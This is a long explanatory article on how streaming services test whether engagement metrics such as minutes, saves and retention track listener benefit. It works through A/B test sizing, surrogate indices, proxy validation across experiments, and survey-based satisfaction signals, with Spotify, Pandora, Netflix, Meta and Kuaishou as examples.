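| Metric that serves someone else | The service gives them a bonus because they cost it less. | See whether they disappear when the recommender ignores royalty rates. | Disclosure, equal royalty rates or a different aim |

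These problems can occur together. A spammer might choose piano music because sleeping listeners don't skip it, and a service might be slow to act if the tracks cost it little. A misaligned metric led to the promotion of the white noise podcasts, but the proposed removal would have increased Spotify's profit.

Measuring listener benefit more accurately would help most with the misaligned metric. It would also make cheating harder, since imitating a person who is glad to have heard a song is harder for a bot than playing it. It wouldn't be enough if the service's own interests were the problem, because a company could know how much less its listeners enjoyed the cheaper songs and still decide that the savings were worth it.

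## How can an experiment show that a metric has stopped tracking the outcome?

A metric has stopped tracking an outcome when a change raises the metric but leaves the outcome unchanged or worse, so an experiment has to measure both. Most published experiments use retention or another form of later use as the outcome. These experiments can show that minutes or likes no longer predict lasting use, but they cannot show whether listeners are better off, and even lasting use is hard to measure.

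### Millions of listeners for a tenth of a point

Suppose 70 percent of listeners are still using a service after six months, and a new playlist recommender would change that by 0.1 percentage points. On a service with 100 million listeners, that is 100,000 people. Chou gives the standard formula for how many people each group in a test needs:

*n* = 2 × (*z* + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

With *z* = 1.96, a change that does nothing has a 5 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Together they make the first part of the formula about 16. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who stay, so the test needs

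16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.001² ≈ 3.4 million

listeners in each group, and then six months of waiting. An effect half as large would need four times as many people. An early signal is far cheaper. If half of all listeners save a song in their first week and the change raises that share by one point, 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 40,000 listeners per group are enough.

Chou notes that most changes to a subscription service affect retention so little that only very large tests can detect the effect. With 500,000 people per group, a test would detect a true fall in retention of 0.1 points about one time in five. If a team launched ten changes that each lowered retention by 0.1 points, tests of this size would miss about eight of them.

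### Guardrails and proxies that disagree

Companies try to catch such losses with *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse for a change to be released. According to Schultzberg, teams at Spotify look at these alongside *success metrics*, which a change is meant to improve. A test of a new playlist might use saves as the success metric, and skips, crashes and cancellations as guardrails.

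Launching only if the confidence interval for a guardrail metric excludes any loss bigger than the team is willing to accept is a stricter rule than checking whether the metric fell significantly. Suppose the team will accept a loss of up to 0.1 points in retention, and a test with 500,000 people per group puts the effect at −0.05 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.13. Under the stricter rule, the change fails because the interval includes losses bigger than 0.1 points, and the team needs a larger test. A careless team would count the guardrail as passed because the fall isn't statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a loss of 0.2 points.

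A metric can also improve because people left, if it counts only those who stayed. Suppose 100 people get the old playlist, and the 70 who stay play 100 minutes a week each. Another 100 get the new one, and the 60 who stay play 110 minutes each. Minutes per remaining listener are 10 percent higher with the new playlist, but minutes per person assigned to it are lower, at 66 instead of 70, because it drove away some of the lighter listeners.

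Schultzberg also recommends using several different proxies that all correlate with the long-term outcome. The brighter save button, for example, would increase saves but might not increase plays of the saved songs, and a team tracking both would have reason to doubt the increase in saves. Minutes, streams and session length would be a poor set of proxies, since anything that keeps the music running raises all three. Schultzberg suggests splitting forecasts of customer lifetime value into components in the same way, and being suspicious if only one moves.

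Metrics can disagree by chance. If a team tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant even when the change does nothing. Metrics can also mislead when they agree, as in the kitchen example, where minutes, skips and daily visits all look good. Guardrail metrics cover only harms that somebody thought of in advance.

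### Keeping some listeners on the old version

A holdout gives slow harms time to appear. After an A/B test, Spotify often releases a change to 90 percent of users and leaves 10 percent on the old version for several weeks. Schultzberg says this lets the company measure retention at six weeks, for example, if not over the long term. Using unequal groups means fewer people go without the new version. To detect a change of 0.1 points, the holdout needs about 1.9 million people if the other group is nine times as large, compared with 3.4 million if the groups are equal.

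Whether six weeks is long enough depends on how fast people react. The best evidence for audio comes from an experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora varied the number of advertisements that almost 35 million listeners heard. It assigned nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, to three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. Another 10 percent kept the usual arrangement. Everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months. The groups heard fewer advertisements than planned, between 2.7 and 5.0 an hour, because Pandora didn't always have one to play and the experiment covered only its mobile app.

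| Effect of 1 percent more advertising | At the start | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hours listened | −0.02% | −0.070% |
| Days with any listening | −0.025% | −0.076% |

The effects kept growing for most of the experiment and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have found the right direction but only about a third of the eventual effect. An underestimate that large can reverse a decision. If Pandora had been willing to lose up to 1 percent of listening hours, a 30 percent increase in advertising would have looked acceptable at first, when the loss was 0.6 percent, but the loss eventually reached 2.1 percent.

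How people cut back matters for the choice of proxy. Goli and colleagues attribute about 18 percent of the lost hours to shorter listening on days when people used Pandora, 42 percent to fewer such days, and 40 percent to people who were no longer listening at all in the final month. A team that tracked only listening time per active day would have missed more than four fifths of the lost hours. Goli and colleagues suggest that something outside the app, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long people listen once they start.

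A later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users ran for 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effects on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effects on subscriptions settled in less than six months. The right length for a test therefore depends on the outcome being measured, even on the same service.

Listeners may take more or less time to notice a worse recommender than to notice extra advertisements. But a playlist that slowly goes stale resembles a slightly heavier load of advertisements, in that no single morning is bad enough to make anyone leave. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week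 test would capture 29 percent of it.

### Effects that fade or reverse

Other effects shrink with time. When Pinterest, an image-sharing site, tested notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7 percent at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5 percent. Part of the initial gain was probably a *novelty effect*, a reaction to the change being new. One company at the workshop therefore ignores the first few days of every test. Participants disagreed about how often novelty would alter a decision. It would not have done so at Pinterest, since the badges still increased the number of daily users.

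Changes to the quality of content are more worrying because their effect on engagement can reverse over time, so a short test can favour lower-quality content. Facebook switched off some of its ranking's quality rules, including rules against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was above the level in the holdout.

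Measuring what remains of an effect after a treatment ends doesn't test whether the effect would have worn off as the novelty faded. In the Spotify podcast experiment, the gains from personal recommendations shrank soon after the test, but Holtz and colleagues point out that Spotify also briefly removed the "Podcasts to Try" row from the app at that time, so people saw far fewer podcasts of any kind. The drop therefore doesn't show that listeners would have lost interest in the recommendations if Spotify had kept showing them.

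Many companies use a long holdout to measure the combined effect of a series of changes, which can hide a harmful one. If three changes alter retention by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6 points, and the effects add up, the holdout shows a gain of 0.2 points and the harmful change stays in place. Maintaining an old version also takes engineering work, and the people in the holdout miss out on any real improvement.

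Short tests over-represent active users. Someone who opens the app once a month has less than a one in four chance of appearing in a seven-day test, yet these occasional listeners may be the most likely to leave.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

*Surrogates* are early measurements that predict a change's effect on a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how to combine several of them:

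1. Take older data in which both the early measurements and the later outcome are known.
2. Use these data to learn a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements.
3. Apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment.
4. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Suppose that in the old data, each extra day of listening in the first fortnight is associated with retention 2 percentage points higher, and each newly discovered artist with retention 1 point higher. If a new playlist adds 0.05 days and 0.1 artists per person, the predicted increase in retention is 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 points.

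Athey and colleagues prove that this gives the true average effect if three conditions hold. The first is *unconfoundedness*, which means that nothing that affects the outcomes also influences who gets which version in the experiment, after accounting for what was known about people beforehand. Random assignment meets this condition.

The second is *surrogacy*. For people with the same early measurements *S* and the same characteristics *X* before the test, the version they received, *W*, must carry no further information about the outcome *Y*:

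*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

Two listeners who were alike before the test might both play 600 minutes in the first fortnight, one from a varied playlist and the other from a repetitive one. If the second listener is more likely to have left the service by the summer, surrogacy fails, because the harm from repetition had not yet shown up in her minutes.

The third condition is *comparability*, which means that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old data as in the new experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of discounts on a subscription service, gives the example of a company that breaks this condition by changing what counts as reading an article. A music service that began to count a stream after 60 seconds instead of 30 would have the same problem.

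Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme, rather than trusting surrogacy case by case. Caution is needed partly because surrogacy can't be tested when one dataset contains the treatment and the other contains the outcome. To find out whether its surrogates work, a service has to follow at least some tests to the end.

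### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Step 2 relies on differences between people, and those may have little to do with what a change would do to any one of them. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, has a small algebraic example that shows how easily this goes wrong. Put into terms of listening hours, it runs as follows:

- early listening = effect of the new playlist + free time
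- later listening = early listening + free time

In the old data nobody had the new playlist, so early listening equals free time and later listening is exactly twice early listening. Fitted to these data, the formula predicts two later hours for every extra early hour. The new playlist adds one early hour and one later hour, but the formula predicts two later hours. The prediction is too high even though the playlist's whole effect passes through early listening, because the formula's estimate of the effect of early listening also includes the effect of free time.

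Hidden causes can make a metric exaggerate an effect on the outcome, or even point in the wrong direction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

More data and more statistical controls don't reliably help. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of advertising from the 18 million listeners whose advertising Pandora had not altered. The experiment had shown that one more advertisement an hour reduces listening by 2.1 percent.

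| Method | Estimated effect on hours of one more advertisement an hour |
|---|---|
| The experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners with each other | −3.5% |
| The same, with controls for age, postcode and past listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand across regions and age groups | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated the method, the further its estimate was from the experiment's. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same message. Someone who listens all day reaches those limits and then hears fewer advertisements, so long listening causes light advertising as well as resulting from it. A team that finds in its logs that listeners who save a lot stay longer has the same difficulty separating cause from effect, although the estimates here concern advertising rather than a proxy.

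Sometimes a service can correct a prediction while the test is still running. Chen describes a streaming service that adds people to a test over twelve weeks and wants to know their retention after 90 days. After four months, the result is in for about a third of them. The method Chen recommends starts from those known results and uses the predictions only to refine them:

estimate = known effect + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect for those with known results)

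Suppose the known effect is +0.3 points, and the predicted effect is +0.5 for the same people but +0.3 for everyone. This suggests that the effect happened to be larger among the people with known results. With λ, the weight on the predictions, at 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.2. A bad prediction formula makes this estimate less precise than it could be, but doesn't systematically push it up or down. The method assumes that the people with known results differ from the rest only by chance, which fails if, for example, the first to join were unusually keen.

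A gap between this estimate and the surrogate's prediction suggests that surrogacy has failed, but many failures are too small for this check to detect. In data on 64,000 retail customers, the surrogate was off by 24.9 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2 percent of the time. The check detected the failure in just 11 percent of Chen's random splits of the data. It did detect the problem in an advertising dataset with 14 million users. Larger tests can detect smaller failures, but they also give narrower confidence intervals, which smaller failures can make unreliable. Chen therefore advises treating a gap as a warning, but never treating the absence of one as proof that surrogacy holds.

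### Testing a proxy on past experiments

A better way to judge a proxy is to check whether changes that raised it also raised the outcome, using experiments that ran long enough to measure both. The six invented tests below use minutes played in the first two weeks as the proxy and retention after six months as the outcome.

| Test | True effect on minutes | True effect on retention | Measured effect on minutes | Measured effect on retention | Minutes, first half of users | Retention, second half of users |
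|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1% | +0.1 | +3% | +0.3 | 0% | +0.6 |
| B | −1% | +0.1 | −3% | −0.1 | −1% | −0.3 |
| C | +1% | −0.1 | −1% | −0.3 | +1% | −0.5 |
| D | −1% | −0.1 | +1% | +0.1 | +4% | −0.2 |
| E | 0% | 0 | +3% | +0.3 | +1% | +0.5 |
| F | 0% | 0 | −3% | −0.3 | −5% | −0.1 |
| Correlation | 0 | | 0.89 | | 0 | |

Retention is in percentage points, and each correlation is between its column and the next one. The true effects on minutes and retention are unrelated, so minutes are useless as a proxy for retention here. But the two measured effects have the same sign in all six tests and a correlation of 0.89, so a team that saw only the measured columns would think minutes were an excellent proxy.

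The two measures agree because they come from the same people and so share the same random noise. In test E, chance put more keen listeners in the group with the new version. Keen listeners play more minutes and also stay longer, so both measures went up although the change did nothing. In test F, more keen listeners landed in the other group, and both measures went down.

The last two columns show how to remove the false correlation by splitting each test's users at random into two halves, then comparing the effect on minutes in one half with the effect on retention in the other. Any real effect is the same in both halves, but the chance errors are independent, so the false correlation disappears. In this table it is exactly zero because the numbers were chosen that way. With six real tests it would be zero only on average, and a team would need many more tests to tell a good proxy from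 a bad one.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the mathematics. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and for the measured effects it has two parts:

measured covariance = covariance of true effects + 2 × covariance across users / users per group

Part of the apparent relationship between the proxy and the outcome across tests is noise. Running more tests of the same size doesn't shrink that part, and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Larger tests do shrink it, but slowly. In the settings Chou and colleagues use for their simulation, with a million users per group, noise makes up half of the apparent relationship. Sigerson and colleagues mention a simple way to see the problem in one's own data, which is to shuffle the records of who received which version. Shuffling removes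 any real effects, but the proxy and the outcome will still appear to move together across tests.

Netflix used splitting to choose a rule for deciding which changes to launch. Chou and colleagues applied three rules to 123 past tests, using some of each test's users to pick a winner and the rest to measure the gain in the company's main metric. A rule based partly on a new proxy would have produced an estimated 33 percent more gain than the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so chance remains a possible explanation, but Netflix adopted the rule. Without splitting, this rule had looked far better than a second candidate that also used the new proxy, but the two were about equal when the users were split.

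### How often do surrogates lead to the same decision?

The 95 percent agreement at Netflix between decisions after two weeks and after two months comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known check of surrogates. For each of 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of personalisation, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days. They then checked whether the prediction and the direct measurement led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference).

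Agreement in 95 percent of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the versions had no significant effect over the 63 days, so always answering "no difference" would have been right 79 percent of the time. Some agreement was also guaranteed because the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the outcome, a daily average over all 63 days. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The prediction showed no significant effect for 86.5 percent of versions, against 79 percent for the direct measurement, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5 percent, more than the 5 percent that the reported agreement implies.

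Of the versions that a company would have launched based on the surrogate, 79 percent were also significantly better over two months, and none were significantly worse. But it would have launched only 65 percent of the versions it would have chosen using the two-month measurement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements, and that it could run up to four times as many tests if each lasted two weeks. The shorter tests are therefore a good choice for a company that mainly wants to find improvements quickly.

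It is less reassuring about slow harm. The surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself, not a different behaviour such as likes, and the workshop participants said such early measurements are often hard to beat. Also, 63 days is not very long, given that the effect of Pandora's advertising after two months was still a fraction of what it became.

Later work has tried to use weaker assumptions. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (October 2026) predicts long-term effects from the average results of many past experiments instead of from individual users. This allows the link between early and late behaviour to vary from person to person in ways that would invalidate the original surrogate index, as long as the link between average effects is stable. However, the approach requires many long experiments. A method that uses 14 daily measurements needs at least 14 experiments, and typically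 many more.

Few companies have that many experiments, and the experiments also have to be of the right kind. Most of the workshop participants thought that a surrogate works only for changes similar to those it was learned from. A surrogate that predicts well for changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to playlists.

### Groups for which the proxy points the wrong way

A proxy can pass all these checks on average and still mislead a team about some listeners. In Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, the remedy is a program that looks for such groups. It gives each proxy a score between 0 and 1:

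score = 0.6 × *C* + 0.2 × *D* + 0.2 × (1 − *F*)

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. *F* is the share of "fragile" groups, in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for everyone.

Amudala tried the program on 80 simulated tests, 50 made from a large advertising trial and 30 from the records of 7,176 users of a video app. For the best proxy, 13 percent of the groups in the advertising data were fragile, compared with 68 percent in the video data. Still, launching whatever raised the proxy led to the right decision in about 98 percent of tests on average. A good average result can therefore hide many groups in which the effect runs in the opposite direction.

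The right decision was to launch in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so a team that launched everything without looking at the data would have done just as well. The measured effect in a small group can also change sign by chance, and the program doesn't correct for this. If each video test used different people, a group had only about 48 members. Chance alone would make about half of such groups look fragile, so the rest of the 68 percent must come from real differences between groups or from how the tests were built.

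The definition of a fragile group is a bigger difficulty, because it compares a group's proxy with everyone's outcome rather than the group's own. Take a new playlist with these effects:

| Listeners | Share | Minutes per week | Retention | Fragile by this definition? | Does the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | +6 | +1.0 | No | No |
| Regular | 30% | +4 | −1.0 | No | Yes |
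| Heavy | 20% | −3 | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| Everyone | 100% | +3.6 | +0.1 | | |

Regular listeners play more but leave more often, which is the failure a team would want to find. The program misses them because their minutes rise along with overall retention. Instead, it flags the heavy listeners, whose minutes correctly indicate that the change is bad for them. The flag is still useful because it draws attention to that harm. To find the regular listeners, the program would have to compare minutes and retention within each group.

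Detecting a change in one group's retention takes as many people from that group as a full test needs in total. If the group makes up a tenth of all listeners, detecting a change of 0.1 points takes about 34 million listeners on each version. In practice, a team can therefore check only a few large groups for differences in retention. It should define them by what people did before the test, because a new playlist that makes people listen more will also move some of them into a more active group.

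### When both groups are affected

Every method so far compares people who got one version with people who got another, so a harm that reaches both groups equally cancels out. If musicians shorten their songs to suit a new recommender, the listeners in the holdout hear the shorter songs too. Harm can also spread to both groups if the old and new recommenders learn from a shared log, because changes in what people play under the new one soon influence what the old one recommends.

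A service could instead compare whole countries or cities, which would at least keep the logs separate. But Goli and colleagues note that tests on geographical areas often have little statistical power because there are so few areas. Songs also cross borders, so this comparison wouldn't isolate a change in how musicians write.

The simplest shared harm comes from a flaw that both versions have. If the old and new recommenders both keep playing songs that listeners loved in the autumn, an A/B test between them will show no difference, even if both groups have grown very tired of those songs.

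## What can be learned by asking listeners directly?

If everyone in an A/B test is tired of the same songs, the simplest way to find out is to ask them. The listener in the kitchen could explain in one sentence what months of play data did not show.

A survey can estimate how many people are glad they heard a playlist. Interviews reach fewer people but can reveal reasons that nobody thought to put in a survey. In a listening study, researchers choose what people hear and then ask about it. Listeners can also describe benefits that Spotify's play counts don't record, such as concerts they attended because of a playlist. In *A decade of Spotify’s Discover Weekly has changed my musical landscape*, a What Hi-Fi? writer credits the playlist with "nothing but good things", though it has also "cost me a fortune in gig tickets".

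*Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build recommenders rely heavily on quantitative metrics. It recommends regular user studies, partly because some problems appear only after very long use.

Listeners can be wrong about their own tastes, however. They are probably more reliable about a song they have just heard than about what they would like in general.

### The question and the moment

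Spotify says that when it asks listeners what they love most about the service, more than 81 percent cite personalisation. The question presupposes that they love something. Someone could name personalisation as Spotify's best feature and still think her recommendations have got worse.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform. They collected answers in 18 countries and checked whether each answer helped predict if the person would return the next day, beyond what the person's past activity already predicted.

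| Question added to the forecast | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more like it? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

The researchers, who work at Meta, conclude that the last question is the most useful for predicting retention. But the first is a closer measure of listener benefit, even though it doesn't predict return. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites research showing that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The listener in the kitchen could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return and that the playlist is barely worth her time. A company that keeps only the questions that predict return will tend to discard the ones that would reveal her problem.

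The timing of a survey also affects whose opinions it captures. Meta's surveys appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a questionnaire at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. This rule avoids asking people who have hardly seen the video, but it also leaves out those who disliked it at once. Suppose 100 people start a song, 40 dislike it and skip it immediately, and 45 of the other 60 enjoy it. Surveying only those who stayed would give a satisfaction rate of 75 percent, compared with 45 percent for everyone who started the song.

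### When satisfied listeners answer twice as often

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from the rest. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of a song recommender whose users usually rate songs they like or dislike but seldom rate those they feel neutral about. The ratings make opinion look more divided than it is.

Suppose a service asks 10,000 listeners whether they are satisfied with their playlists, and half are. If 6 percent of the satisfied listeners answer but only 3 percent of the dissatisfied ones do, the service receives 300 satisfied answers and 150 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction appears to be 67 percent.

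The remedy is the inverse propensity weighting that researchers also use on listening logs. Each answer counts as 1 divided by the chance that such a person would answer:

- satisfied: 300 / 0.06 = 5,000
- dissatisfied: 150 / 0.03 = 5,000
- corrected satisfaction = 5,000 / 10,000 = 50%

The service can't do this calculation because it doesn't know how satisfied the people who didn't answer are. It can only estimate response rates from things it knows about everyone, such as how much they listen. The table shows two situations that both produce 300 satisfied and 150 dissatisfied answers.

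| | Heavy listeners | Occasional listeners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| True satisfaction | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Situation 1: response depends only on how much people listen** | | | |
| Response rate | 7% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Satisfaction among those who answer | 80% | 20% | 67% |
| Satisfaction after weighting | | | 50% |
| **Situation 2: satisfied people answer twice as often in both groups** | | | |
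| Response rate | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Satisfaction among those who answer | 89% | 33% | 67% |
| Satisfaction after weighting | | | 61% |

Weighting by listening removes the whole error in the first situation but only a third of it in the second. The service could not tell from the answers that 61 percent was still too high. To find out, it could offer a small random group of listeners a free month for answering, then compare their satisfaction with the weighted figure.

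*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of weighting at TikTok. Its model estimates the chance that a person will answer a survey about a given video, and one of the most important inputs is how many surveys that person has answered before. In a test of a new ranking, the share of answers that reported sexual content fell by 1.44 percent in the raw data and by 3.9 percent in the weighted data. If the weights are right, the raw data showed less than half of the improvement. But the same model produced the weights used to train the new ranking and to evaluate it, so a mistake in the model could affect both.

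Yu and colleagues also concede that some people answer at random. Weighting can make this worse, since a careless tap from someone with a 2 percent chance of answering counts as 50 answers.

### Turning rare answers into a ranking

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and people answer fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every hundred days, so the recommender has to predict her satisfaction largely from other people's answers.

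The questionnaire asks whether the viewer is satisfied with the video, and she can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". If the engineers simply mixed these answers with the billions of clicks and viewing times in the training data, the answers would have almost no influence. Li and colleagues therefore give them a separate route into the model:

1. The main network learns from behaviour, as before. For pairs of videos, it learns to score the one that drew the better reaction higher.
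2. The engineers add a small set of extra weights, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Only questionnaire answers can change these weights, but the main network can use them.
3. A second network uses the extra weights to predict which of two videos would get the better answer. Its training can't alter the main network.
4. A further training step moves the main network's own scores towards the order in the answers.
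5. When the app ranks videos for viewers, it uses only the main network's scores.

Step 4 adapts *direct preference optimisation*, a method for training language models on human choices. For a video that satisfied the viewer (+) and one that didn't (−), training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(*m*₊/*q*₊) − log(*m*₋/*q*₋)])

where *m* is the main network's score, *q* is the second network's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the second network scores the two videos 0.8 and 0.4, while the main network gives both 0.5. The loss is 0.728. If the main network moves to 0.8 and 0.4 as well, the loss falls to 0.693, and it keeps falling if the main network separates the videos further. The second network thus acts as a moving reference point that changes as new answers arrive.

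Kuaishou tested the method for seven days on 5.1 percent of its main traffic, in two settings that the paper doesn't name.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Viewing time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

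The gains are small. If 60 percent of answers had been "Satisfied", a relative rise of 0.93 percent would bring that to about 60.6 percent. Li and colleagues describe the main improvements as statistically significant but don't give confidence intervals or describe any correction for who answers. Because the questionnaire appears only after seven seconds, a video that drives unhappy viewers away before then could look more satisfying.

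Still, the results show that a service can use very rare answers without losing engagement. Satisfaction and engagement both rose here, so the results don't show what would happen if the two conflicted.

Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video also reacted to it more positively than they did to videos on average, and those who said they were dissatisfied reacted less positively. This suggests that most people answer sincerely. The answers are most valuable when they disagree with behaviour, as they would in the kitchen example, because there would be no need to collect them if the two always agreed.

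### Is a predicted answer one more proxy?

A predicted survey answer is a proxy for a real answer, which is itself a proxy for listener benefit. The prediction can also remain close to the old metrics. In Meta's system, its inputs include forecasts of likes and other engagement, so the survey mostly changes how the system combines signals it already had.

Meta's ranking raises a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer to the question about returning is above 76 percent, and lowers it if the chance is below 38 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues set the lower threshold so that about 60 percent of the videos below it would get a negative answer. Leaving neutral answers aside, this means people would have welcomed about 40 percent of the videos that the ranking lowers.

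In a 14-day test, "not interested" reports fell by 2.6 percent and sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish long-term value to users, and that their question covers one recommendation rather than a whole session.

The highest predicted answers will also tend to be too high, because of the winner's curse, but the service can measure this error by continuing to survey listeners. If the model predicts that 80 percent of listeners will be satisfied with its top songs, and only 65 percent of a random sample say they are (after correcting for who answers), the prediction is 15 points too high. A service that logs only minutes played can't make this check, because it has no answers to compare them with.

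The service should also ask a question whose answers it doesn't use to train the recommender. The listener in the kitchen might rate each song "Satisfied" even though the playlist as a whole has gone stale. Asking her at the end of the month whether she was glad to have had the playlist could reveal that. If the team later trained the recommender on those answers too, it would need another independent check.

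### Complaints about Discover Weekly

Some listeners complain without being asked for feedback. One subscriber, who had enjoyed Spotify's Discover Weekly for a decade, wrote *Discover Weekly has become unusable*. After the June 2025 update, they found that even the songs by artists they liked were mostly ones they didn't care for. They asked what Spotify's engagement metrics showed, but the only reply came from a volunteer who doesn't work for the company.

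That update is unlikely to explain every complaint. RouteNote's *Spotify’s famed Discover Weekly playlist gets big update* (2025), published two days after Spotify announced the update, already mentions reports that recommendations had got worse, and links to an article from May. It adds that Spotify said in May it had changed the playlist's algorithms and genre accuracy. Comparing listeners' opinions in spring and autumn would therefore mix the effects of at least two changes.

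Spotify's published figures count streams and discoveries, not listeners' opinions. Spotify's *Discover Weekly Turns 10*, which announced the June update, says that the playlist leads to more than 56 million discoveries of new artists a week, 77 percent of them emerging artists, and that people have streamed more than 100 billion tracks from it. Spotify gave the same total a year later, according to PPC Land's *Discover Weekly gains 100 billion streams as Spotify updates Release Radar* (2026). A running total can't fall, even if the playlist gets worse. The weekly discovery figure can, but Spotify published it on the day of the update, too early to measure the update's effect.

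The complaints could still be accurate even if weekly listening and discoveries had both risen afterwards. Suppose 90 of 100 devoted fans and 310 of 900 other listeners play the list in a typical week. After an update, 60 fans and 440 others play it. The weekly audience has grown from 400 to 500, but a third of the fans who used to play the list have stopped.

A listener's discoveries can also rise while her enjoyment falls. If a discovery means hearing an artist for the first time, a playlist with twenty new artists produces more discoveries than one with ten, even if she likes only two of the twenty and four of the ten.

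Forum posts can't show how common such disappointment is, because contented listeners have little reason to start a thread. The satisfied writer at What Hi-Fi? is no more representative. Complaints are more useful for suggesting what to look for. This complaint suggests that the recommender was choosing suitable artists but the wrong songs. A team could investigate that by checking whether long-time users had begun to skip more songs by artists they follow.

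To settle the dispute, Spotify would need to have kept a random group of listeners on the old version and asked them the same question as listeners on the new one. It would also need to have surveyed people who had stopped playing Discover Weekly, since a survey shown only inside the playlist would miss the most dissatisfied listeners.

### Letting listeners say what they want

Instead of asking for opinions, a service can let listeners make requests. Spotify has added several ways to do this.

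| Tool | What the listener can do | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Discover Weekly genre buttons (June 2025) | Choose from up to five genres to get a new list of 30 tracks | Premium subscribers |
| Prompted Playlist | Describe a playlist in her own words, and have it refresh daily or weekly | Announced as a beta for Premium subscribers in New Zealand, the United States and Canada |
| Spoken assistant (July 2026) | Ask aloud for music and refine the choice with follow-up requests | Beta for Premium subscribers on iOS and Android |
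| Editable Taste Profile (September 2026) | Read a summary of her tastes and type what she wants more or less of | Beta for adult Premium subscribers in the United States and New Zealand |

Some of these tools let a listener ask for music that her plays would never show she wanted. For example, one of Spotify's suggested prompts is for songs that she has saved but played no more than once.

The assistant could help people whose hands are busy. TechNews' *終於可以口頭要求 Spotify 放音樂！Spotify 開放 Beta 版 AI 音樂助理功能* (2026) gives the example of changing the music while riding or driving. *Spotify’s new conversational AI can play tracks you request* (Mangalam, 2026) adds that the assistant can answer questions about music. The listener in the kitchen could ask for something fresher without drying her hands, if the phone could pick up her voice from the next room.

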